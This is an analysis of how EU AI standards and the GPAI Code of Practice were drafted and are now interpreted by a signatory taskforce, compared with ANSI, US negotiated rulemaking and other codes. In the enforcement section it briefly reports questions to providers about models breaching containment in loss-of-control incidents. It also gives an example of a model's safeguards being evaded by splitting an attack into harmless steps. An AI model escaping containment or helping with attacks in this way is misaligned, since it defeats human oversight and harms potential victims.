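In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to publish standards after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual second vote. ETUC's newsletter that December reported strict time limits for resolving comments. The consumer body ANEC accepts that timely standards matter but insists faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. A small drafting group is quicker partly because fewer people can object, so speed and inclusiveness are hard to reconcile.

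#### Could JTC 21 borrow the rules for the Chairs?

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It asked the European Commission to bring in rules like those for its own expert groups, with published affiliations and minutes, disclosure of consultants' clients and a more balanced membership. The Commission replied that its expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said that applying this requirement to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise".

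The AI Office applied this kind of conflict-of-interest rule to the Chairs of the GPAI code and obtained the companies' expertise through comments and workshops. Such a rule therefore doesn't have to cut drafters off from industry if drafters and advisers are different people. JTC 21's experts both advise and write, so it would have to change more than its disclosure rules to work that way.

The Commission's argument is weaker against publishing names and minutes, because publishing them would exclude nobody. It cited confidentiality and the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the standards they produce. In the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Teresa Anjinho wrote that important issues remained, especially the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and the committee's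 composition.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the standards bodies and reviews the substance of their work, but she encouraged it to press those bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission has meanwhile proposed a new law on European standardisation with added transparency and inclusivity requirements (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

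Two months after the first draft of the GPAI code, *Bias baked in* described the code's drafting as at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21 and predicted that model providers would do "the bulk of the work". The providers had private workshops, but the Chairs wrote the text. In JTC 21, company employees write much of the text, although consumer and union representatives can sit in the same working groups and contradict them.

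### A cap on each group's share

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits other organisations to write standards rather than writing them itself. It requires their committees to follow its *Essential Requirements*, which include openness to anyone directly and materially affected, balance between interests, and a ban on dominance by any one interest, person or organisation.

Committees sort their voting members into interest categories, typically producers, users and a "general interest" group that might include academics, regulators and consumer bodies. Under ANSI's usual test of balance, no category may hold more than one-third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on other committees.

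The normal test for approval is that a majority of members return a ballot and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no vote yes. Suppose a committee has 24 members and all of them vote:

| | Safety standard | Other standard |
|---|---|---|
| Most seats producers can hold | 8 | 12 |
| Yes votes needed | 16 | 16 |
| Votes producers need from others to pass a text | 8 | 4 |
| Can producers block a text alone? | No | Yes |

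The one-third cap stops producers from writing a safety standard by themselves, but they can still block one if they vote together and a single other member abstains. If eight producers vote against a standard and the other 16 members vote for it, it passes with exactly the two-thirds it needs. If one of those 16 abstains, the result is 15 to 8, or 65%, and the standard fails.

Even after a vote, ANSI requires the committee to consider every objection and answer it in writing, with reasons. The committee must show any objection it can't resolve to the voting members, who can then change their votes, and the objector can appeal. The Chairs of the GPAI code had no such duty. The duty to answer objections may help critics with few seats more than the cap does.

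#### Would a cap have changed the AI processes?

Model providers made up about 4% of the GPAI plenary, so a cap would not have affected them. Even industry as a whole, with 32% of the responses to the public consultation, would have narrowly passed the stricter test. A cap also does not reserve seats for small groups.

Sorting participants into categories would have helped providers far more. If the AI Office had replaced the plenary with a committee of 24 and treated model providers as the producers, they could have had eight seats, or 33%. The balance rule, which people usually associate with protecting the public, would then have raised the providers' share about eightfold and given them votes.

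JTC 21 would have had more trouble meeting a cap on industry's share. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 54 company representatives, or 38% of its sample, which is above one-third. Counting consultants as industry raises the share to 55%, which would exceed even the looser limit. The Dutch mirror committee, with 30 of its 52 members from industry, would also exceed it.

All of them might still pass if the committee separated producers from users. A software company that sells a recruitment system and a bank that uses one are both "industry", but they would fall into different categories. If the 30 Dutch industry members split evenly, each half would have 29% of the seats. The separation may be legitimate, because the bank wants things from the software company that the company would prefer not to provide. But both may prefer a lenient rule on questions such as how much bias a system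 may show.

ANSI's cap also depends on labelling participants accurately by interest. It would do little about the consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described, unless they had to register under their paying client's interest.

### Bargaining over the rule itself

In negotiated rulemaking, a US agency invites the people whom a rule will affect to agree on a draft before it proposes one. Congress set out the procedure in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990:

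1. The agency identifies the affected interests and announces a committee, normally of no more than 25 people. Anyone who feels unrepresented can apply to join.
2. The committee meets with a facilitator. The agency has a seat like everyone else.
3. The committee tries to reach consensus, which means that every represented interest agrees, unless the members choose a different definition.
4. The agency normally proposes the agreed text and then takes comments from the public, as it would for any other rule.

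Any group in the talks can therefore block an agreement, but the agency can still write a rule alone if the talks fail. Supporters expected the procedure to save time, because the arguments would happen early, and to prevent lawsuits, because people rarely sue over a text they have accepted.

#### What Coglianese found

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). He found that by the end of 1996 federal agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules, a tiny fraction of their output. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued 12 of them, enough for a rough comparison with its ordinary rules.

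The negotiated EPA rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for a sample of the agency's other rules. Negotiation saved a few months at most, and it required much more work from the participants.

Negotiated rules were challenged in court more often than other EPA rules, although supporters had promised fewer lawsuits. Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules, compared with about a quarter of EPA rules generally and about a third of the significant ones. Coglianese also showed that the 80% litigation rate for EPA rules, often cited to promote negotiation, was far too high. He suggested that negotiation creates new grounds for dispute, such as who had a seat, what the agreement meant and whether the agency had kept to it.

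An agency doesn't always keep to a negotiated agreement. In 1991, oil companies, ethanol producers, environmental groups and others agreed on the outline of EPA rules for cleaner petrol. The government later changed its plans in favour of ethanol, and the oil industry went to court.

#### The replies

Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to invent the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He argued that Coglianese had timed some rules from the wrong dates and had counted delays that had nothing to do with the negotiations. By Harter's count, negotiation was about a third faster. He also thought the lawsuits were less serious than they looked, because several concerned side issues or points on which the agency had departed from the agreement. Coglianese answered in 2001 that Harter's result depended on the cases and dates he had selected.

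With only 12 rules, one lawsuit more or less changes the lawsuit rate by about eight percentage points, so the 50% figure is imprecise. The agency also chose which rules to negotiate. Coglianese's findings look worse for negotiation if it picked the rules most likely to succeed, as the official criteria encouraged, and better if it picked the most bitterly disputed ones. Still, the data rule out the large savings that early supporters had promised, at least for the EPA.

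For *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making* (2000), Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed people who had taken part in eight negotiated and six ordinary EPA rules. Participants in the negotiations were more satisfied with the process and the rule, and said they had learned more. That is a benefit, particularly if the same people have to deal with one another for years. But the satisfaction of the 25 people in the room is weak evidence about those outside it, and people who have spent months on an agreement have a reason to think well of it.

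For the GPAI code, this procedure would have come closest to what Padova and Thess wanted for model providers, whom the Act invites to "participate". It would also have let rightsholders veto the copyright chapter, so the code would probably have had a very vague copyright chapter or none.

### Four other attempts

**Facial recognition in the United States.** In February 2014, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, opened talks on a voluntary privacy code for companies that use facial recognition. Anyone could join. Nine consumer and privacy groups left in June 2015, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and CDT, which would later criticise the third draft of the GPAI code. They had asked companies to agree that, as a minimum, a business should get people's permission before using the technology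 to identify them by name on a public street. After 16 months, they had not found the companies at the talks willing to accept this. The remaining participants published guidelines a year later, without a general duty to get consent.

**Copyright and AI in the United Kingdom.** In 2023, the British government asked its Intellectual Property Office to bring AI developers and rightsholders together to write a voluntary code on the use of copyright works in training. The participants included media organisations such as the BBC and developers such as Microsoft and Stability AI. The government wanted a code by the summer, but in February 2024 it announced that the group could not agree on an effective one. The group had no independent Chairs who could choose a text when the two sides deadlocked. Both sides also had alternatives to an agreement, since Getty Images was already suing Stability AI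 in London and either side could hope for a more favourable law. The government began consulting on changing the law in December 2024.

The companies that were to sign the EU's 2018 code of practice on disinformation also wrote it. A "sounding board" of media organisations, academics, fact-checkers and consumer groups could only comment, and it complained that the text contained no meaningful commitments or measurable objectives. In its 2020 review, the Commission found some benefits but criticised the lack of common indicators. The CCIA study notes that the Commission used a university professor as a "broker" for the 2022 revision. This was a step towards the independent Chairs of the AI codes. Fact-checkers and campaign groups, including Reporters Without Borders, joined the companies as signatories. The new text was longer and had indicators for measuring progress, so the critics' main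 complaint in 2018 eventually had an effect.

China's **TC260** committee writes the country's national cybersecurity standards, including many for AI, under the guidance of its internet regulator. Each standard names the organisations that drafted it, which commonly include companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei alongside state institutes and universities. China's general rules for such committees allow no side more than half of the seats, but they count government departments and research institutes as representatives of the public interest, so the cap doesn't guarantee a place for independent critics. Under TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services, providers must test whether a model refuses at least 95% of a set of prohibited questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The list of drafters shows which companies contributed to the text, which neither JTC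 21 nor the GPAI provider workshops disclosed. It doesn't show what each company asked for or where the regulator overruled it.

### Who walks out, and when?

Campaigners tend to walk out during the drafting. The nine privacy groups did so in 2015, and Reporters Without Borders left the GPAI code before it was finished. In the mid-1980s, farmworker representatives left EPA negotiations on protecting workers from pesticides. Groups that leave give up their remaining influence on the text, but organisers can no longer cite their presence as a sign of support. Leaving makes most sense once a group has lost on the point it cares about most and expects no better offer.

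Companies have less reason to leave at that stage. A large company can attend with little effort and no commitment, and it learns what the rules are likely to be. Companies tend to leave when the commitments are about to matter. Twitter withdrew from the disinformation code in May 2023, a few months before the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the code gained formal status under that law. Meta did not sign the GPAI code.

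The effect of a group leaving depends on whether the talks can continue without it. When talks require unanimity, one important party can end them, as the farmworkers effectively did. The EPA then wrote the rule in the ordinary way. The facial recognition talks needed no particular group, so they continued without any of the main privacy organisations, and the guidelines moved no closer to what those organisations had wanted. The guidelines did lose credibility, which may have mattered to the companies that had hoped to cite them as evidence of responsible behaviour.

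In JTC 21, campaigners have complained at least as strongly as they did about the GPAI code, but many have stayed. The Commission names the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit as active participants, alongside the four accredited bodies. Campaigners probably stay partly because a harmonised standard gains legal effect whether or not they take part, and partly because they can still win arguments inside the working groups, as critics did over the definition of risk. EU funding also helps some of them stay.

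These are a few well-known cases. Groups that leave in protest usually announce it, while a small organisation that runs out of money or staff time just stops attending. Written responses to the GPAI code also declined during the drafting, but only Reporters Without Borders made news by leaving.

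## Who interprets a code after it has been signed?

Only companies that have signed the GPAI code can join the Signatory Taskforce, the group that now discusses how to apply it. This excludes the campaigners, academics and rightsholders who stayed in the drafting process until July 2025. But the taskforce's members can't decide what the code means on their own, because the AI Office chairs their meetings and has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026.

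The final text leaves plenty to interpret. For instance, signatories must act on rightsholders' complaints "within a reasonable time", which one company might read as two weeks and another as six months.

### How the Taskforce works

The Taskforce held its founding meeting on 30 January 2026. The European Commission says its purpose is "to facilitate a coherent application of the Code". *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that signatories can choose whether to join and that most have done so. Only current or prospective model providers can sign the GPAI code, so universities, publishers and campaign groups can't become members. Neither can providers that have refused to sign, such as Meta.

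A document called the Vademecum contains the Taskforce's rules of procedure and its list of members. Werner describes the main arrangements:

- Members exchange views on applying the commitments and discuss new research and technology.
- They may comment on guidance documents, but this doesn't replace the AI Office's formal public consultations.
- The Taskforce may gather insights from third parties.
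- The AI Office calls a meeting at least once a year, on its own initiative or at the members' request.
- It registers the meetings and publishes high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality.

The rule on consultations protects outsiders when the AI Office prepares a formal document, such as a set of guidelines. It protects them much less when the AI Office answers a company's question in a meeting, because the Office would not have consulted on that answer anyway. Every company in the room may still act on it.

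At the founding meeting, members disagreed about how large a majority they should need to invite an outside expert. In a taskforce of 18 where everyone votes, nine companies could keep an expert out under a simple majority rule, seven under a two-thirds rule, and one if the vote had to be unanimous. Companies can have good reasons to want a high threshold, since an evaluator who hears how one of them tests its models may work for a competitor the following month. But companies would probably most like to keep out the experts who are most likely to contradict them.

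### The July meeting

The Taskforce met again on 13 and 27 March and for a fourth time on 17 July, about two weeks before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* covers three subjects from the July meeting.

The first was monitoring models after release. The AI Office presented ways for providers to assess systemic risk using information about how people use a model and how it behaves in practice. This information can reveal what pre-release tests miss. For example, a model might refuse to help with a cyberattack in a test but help users who split the attack into harmless-looking steps. At least one large signatory, Microsoft, had wanted to narrow the code's monitoring duties and objected to them in both of its 2025 lobby papers.

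The second subject was "marginal-risk" clauses in safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they manage systemic risk. Suppose company A is holding back a powerful model until its safeguards are ready, and company B releases a similar model without safeguards. A may argue that its own release would now add little risk, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already use B's. A marginal-risk clause would let A release its model on those grounds. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

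This reading rules out routine use of the clauses, but much depends on what counts as exceptional. Frontier developers release new models every few months. If each release by a careless competitor counted as exceptional, the least careful company would set the standard for all. A broad reading would give every developer in the Taskforce some freedom, although a careful one might prefer a narrow reading that also restrained its rivals.

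CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office went through the final code's copyright duty to publish information about web crawlers and automatically notify rightsholders of changes. This was more a reminder of the duty than an interpretation of it.

CADE reports the AI Office's position on each subject but not the companies' positions. Outsiders can learn roughly what the regulator expects, but not whether a company asked for a more lenient interpretation or what it offered in return. This is still an improvement on the provider workshops held during drafting, whose minutes reportedly never reached the other participants.

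### From a small minority to the whole membership

By one estimate, model providers made up about 4% of participants in the drafting. They now make up the entire Taskforce. This comparison overstates the change, because the Taskforce can't rewrite the code and providers already had their own meetings with the Chairs. But during the drafting, other groups could at least comment on the same text at each stage.

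There are good reasons for a body made up of signatories. Signatories have to apply the code, and many of their questions are too practical to interest anyone else, such as how to fill in a form for a model with several versions. A small developer can learn from companies with large compliance departments. The AI Office can also give all members the same answer at once, which is fairer than privately answering whichever company asked. Companies may also be more candid in private, as in the provider workshops.

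The objection is that the meaning of a rule can change even if its wording doesn't. For example, a company could publish the information about its web crawlers on a page that only a specialist would find, and the other members might see nothing wrong with that. A small publisher who had tried to use the page would notice the problem immediately. If the AI Office accepted the practice in a meeting, rightsholders could lose some of what they gained in the drafting without knowing that anyone had discussed it.

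The AI Office's presence reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Its staff know the arguments that rightsholders and campaigners made during the drafting, and they have no commercial interest in a lenient reading. However, they now hear regularly from model providers about what is difficult or expensive, and may hear from rightsholders and campaigners only when something has gone wrong.

According to Werner, the Taskforce follows a similar model to the Permanent Taskforce of the EU's disinformation code. An important difference is that the disinformation code's 34 signatories in June 2022 included fact-checkers and civil society organisations, according to its website, disinfocode.eu. A taskforce of signatories therefore doesn't have to be limited to regulated companies. The AI Office could let other organisations sign a supporting part of the GPAI code, with commitments of their own, or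 give a few of them permanent observer seats in the Taskforce.

### Where other groups can still be heard

The AI Office has involved outside experts in interpreting the code's requirement for independent outside evaluation, one of its most disputed parts. It held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, and published the European Commission's report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Very strict qualifications could weaken the code, because fewer evaluators would meet them and more providers could use the exception for providers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

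A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get much the same access as employees to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, asks how long such access should last, when a provider may redact or delay the evaluators' findings, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade evaluators. The AI Office will choose participants based on the proposals they must submit, combine the submissions in one document and let those selected comment on it before the workshop.

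This is nearly the reverse of the Taskforce, because the outside experts make the proposals and the AI Office draws on the providers' perspectives. It suits people who have carried out such evaluations or published ideas about them, but is of little use to a writers' association or an anti-discrimination group.

Those groups may find it easier to work through the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board on the whole AI Act. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the Forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, who represents the non-commercial members, works for the European branch of CDT, which had criticised the removal of discrimination from the code's mandatory risks. Catarina Santos Nunes, who represents the commercial members, is an executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company.

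Equal representation at the top gives non-commercial groups more formal standing than they had in the drafting plenary. But the Forum covers much more than the code. The AI Office presented possible topics for the Forum's advice, and members discussed AI companions and AI agents in small groups. A campaigner could not easily use the Forum to contest the AI Office's reading of a particular measure.

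People can take individual cases directly to the AI Office, which has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These tools help people who already know or suspect that a company is breaking the rules. They help less when the AI Office has accepted a lenient interpretation, because outsiders may not know that it has.

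Rightsholders can also try to change the law that the code's copyright chapter is based on. The Commission consulted stakeholders on copyright from 29 September to 3 November 2026, and one of the four subjects was the use of protected content in AI. The Europeana Foundation's *Copyright office hours* (2026), an invitation to cultural heritage professionals, notes that the results might lead to a European copyright reform. A reform would take far longer than a discussion in the Taskforce, but signatories couldn't avoid a new legal duty by the way they interpret the code.

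### Published interpretations

The Commission can also publish its interpretation. It did so in October 2026 for Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the need for clarification was greatest. That measure requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance.

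The report applies the usual methods for interpreting EU law, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of the rule, and general principles such as proportionality. It then compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a checklist.

Considering a measure's purpose can change the judgement of whether a company complies with it. Suppose a company gives the title "head of risk assurance" to the engineer who designed its safeguards. The company might satisfy the measure's wording, because somebody would hold the responsibility. But if assurance is supposed to provide an independent check, the engineer would be checking their own work. For a company with eight employees, proportionality might still favour some overlap between roles.

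The checklist is a recommendation, and providers can argue for another reading. Campaigners and academics can too, because the reasoning is public. A public report like this is therefore a better way to settle a disputed measure than an answer in a closed meeting, although it takes longer. The European Commission published this report more than a year after the code.

### Enforcement as a check on the signatories

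Until August 2026, the AI Office had little power to reject a lenient reading of the code. It can now take measures such as requesting information, obtaining access to models and having them recalled (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can also impose fines.

These powers limit what signatories can agree on, because a company has to comply with the Act, not just the code. If all Taskforce members decided that any competitor's release justified using a marginal-risk clause, the AI Office could still ask one of them how it had reduced its model's risks, test the model and conclude that the company had breached Article 55. The agreement might help the company show that it had acted in good faith, but it wouldn't bind the AI Office. The EU courts would have the final say if the company challenged a fine.

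A remark by the AI Office itself would be harder to dismiss. If its staff had told the Taskforce in July that a practice was acceptable, a company could fairly object to a penalty for the same practice in September. The AI Office therefore has reason to speak cautiously in the meetings, which may explain why its comments on marginal-risk clauses were so general.

The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative, but writes that the office now expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, interpretations of the code also affect companies that refused to sign and have no seat in the Taskforce.

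Independent experts also take part in enforcement. In June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel whose members serve in a personal capacity and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to the information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. Although both companies have signed the code, the AI Office asked them about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

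The check works only if the AI Office has the staff and the will to use it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The following month, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament, argued in an open letter that the EU needs the capacity to verify providers' claims about things like computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They also called for full enforcement of the code, with fines and removal from the market as the last steps.

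These organisations have long wanted strict rules, but their point about verification is sound. The AI Office can correct a bad interpretation only if it finds out that a company is relying on one.

### How the codes will change

The first two-yearly review of the GPAI code is due by July 2027, counting from publication. The European Commission says that new technology, changes in the risks, or experience with applying the rules could prompt a formal update. It promises to share any new text with the signatories "for their consideration".

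Nothing guarantees that the other groups will take part as they did in 2024. The Act's rules on participation concern the "drawing-up" of codes, and the European Commission says only that the AI Office may propose "a streamlined process" for reviews and updates. Such a process would be sensible for replacing an outdated technical reference, but much harder to defend for changing the rules on outside evaluation or copyright, which participants argued over for months.

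Taskforce members will have an advantage in either case. Experience with the code is one of the grounds for updating it, and they will have been reporting theirs to the AI Office since January 2026. They can also threaten not to sign the new version. Campaigners who want to restore a lost measure, such as the checks on third-party datasets, would benefit from collecting evidence of how the current text works in practice before the review begins.

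The marking code has the same two-year limit, so its first review is due by June 2028. Signatories have less room to interpret this code because the Commission planned separate guidelines on Article 50, covering who has to comply, which content counts and what exceptions apply. It consulted the public on the draft guidelines, so people outside the industry could comment on the legal questions. Market surveillance authorities, which are mostly national, judge whether companies that haven't signed comply by other means.

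The marking code is also due to have taskforces, which will be more varied than the GPAI Taskforce even if they admit only signatories. The European Commission allows providers of generative AI systems, professional users of AI tools, and developers of marking and detection technology to sign the relevant section. A company might therefore have to argue that a watermark is unworkable in front of a firm that sells one. The organisers will probably have to split the around 190 signatories into groups. If they separate marking from labelling, the media organisations that publish labelled content may be absent when providers discuss how to mark it. Researchers and campaign groups that neither provide nor use such systems would again have to rely on invitations.
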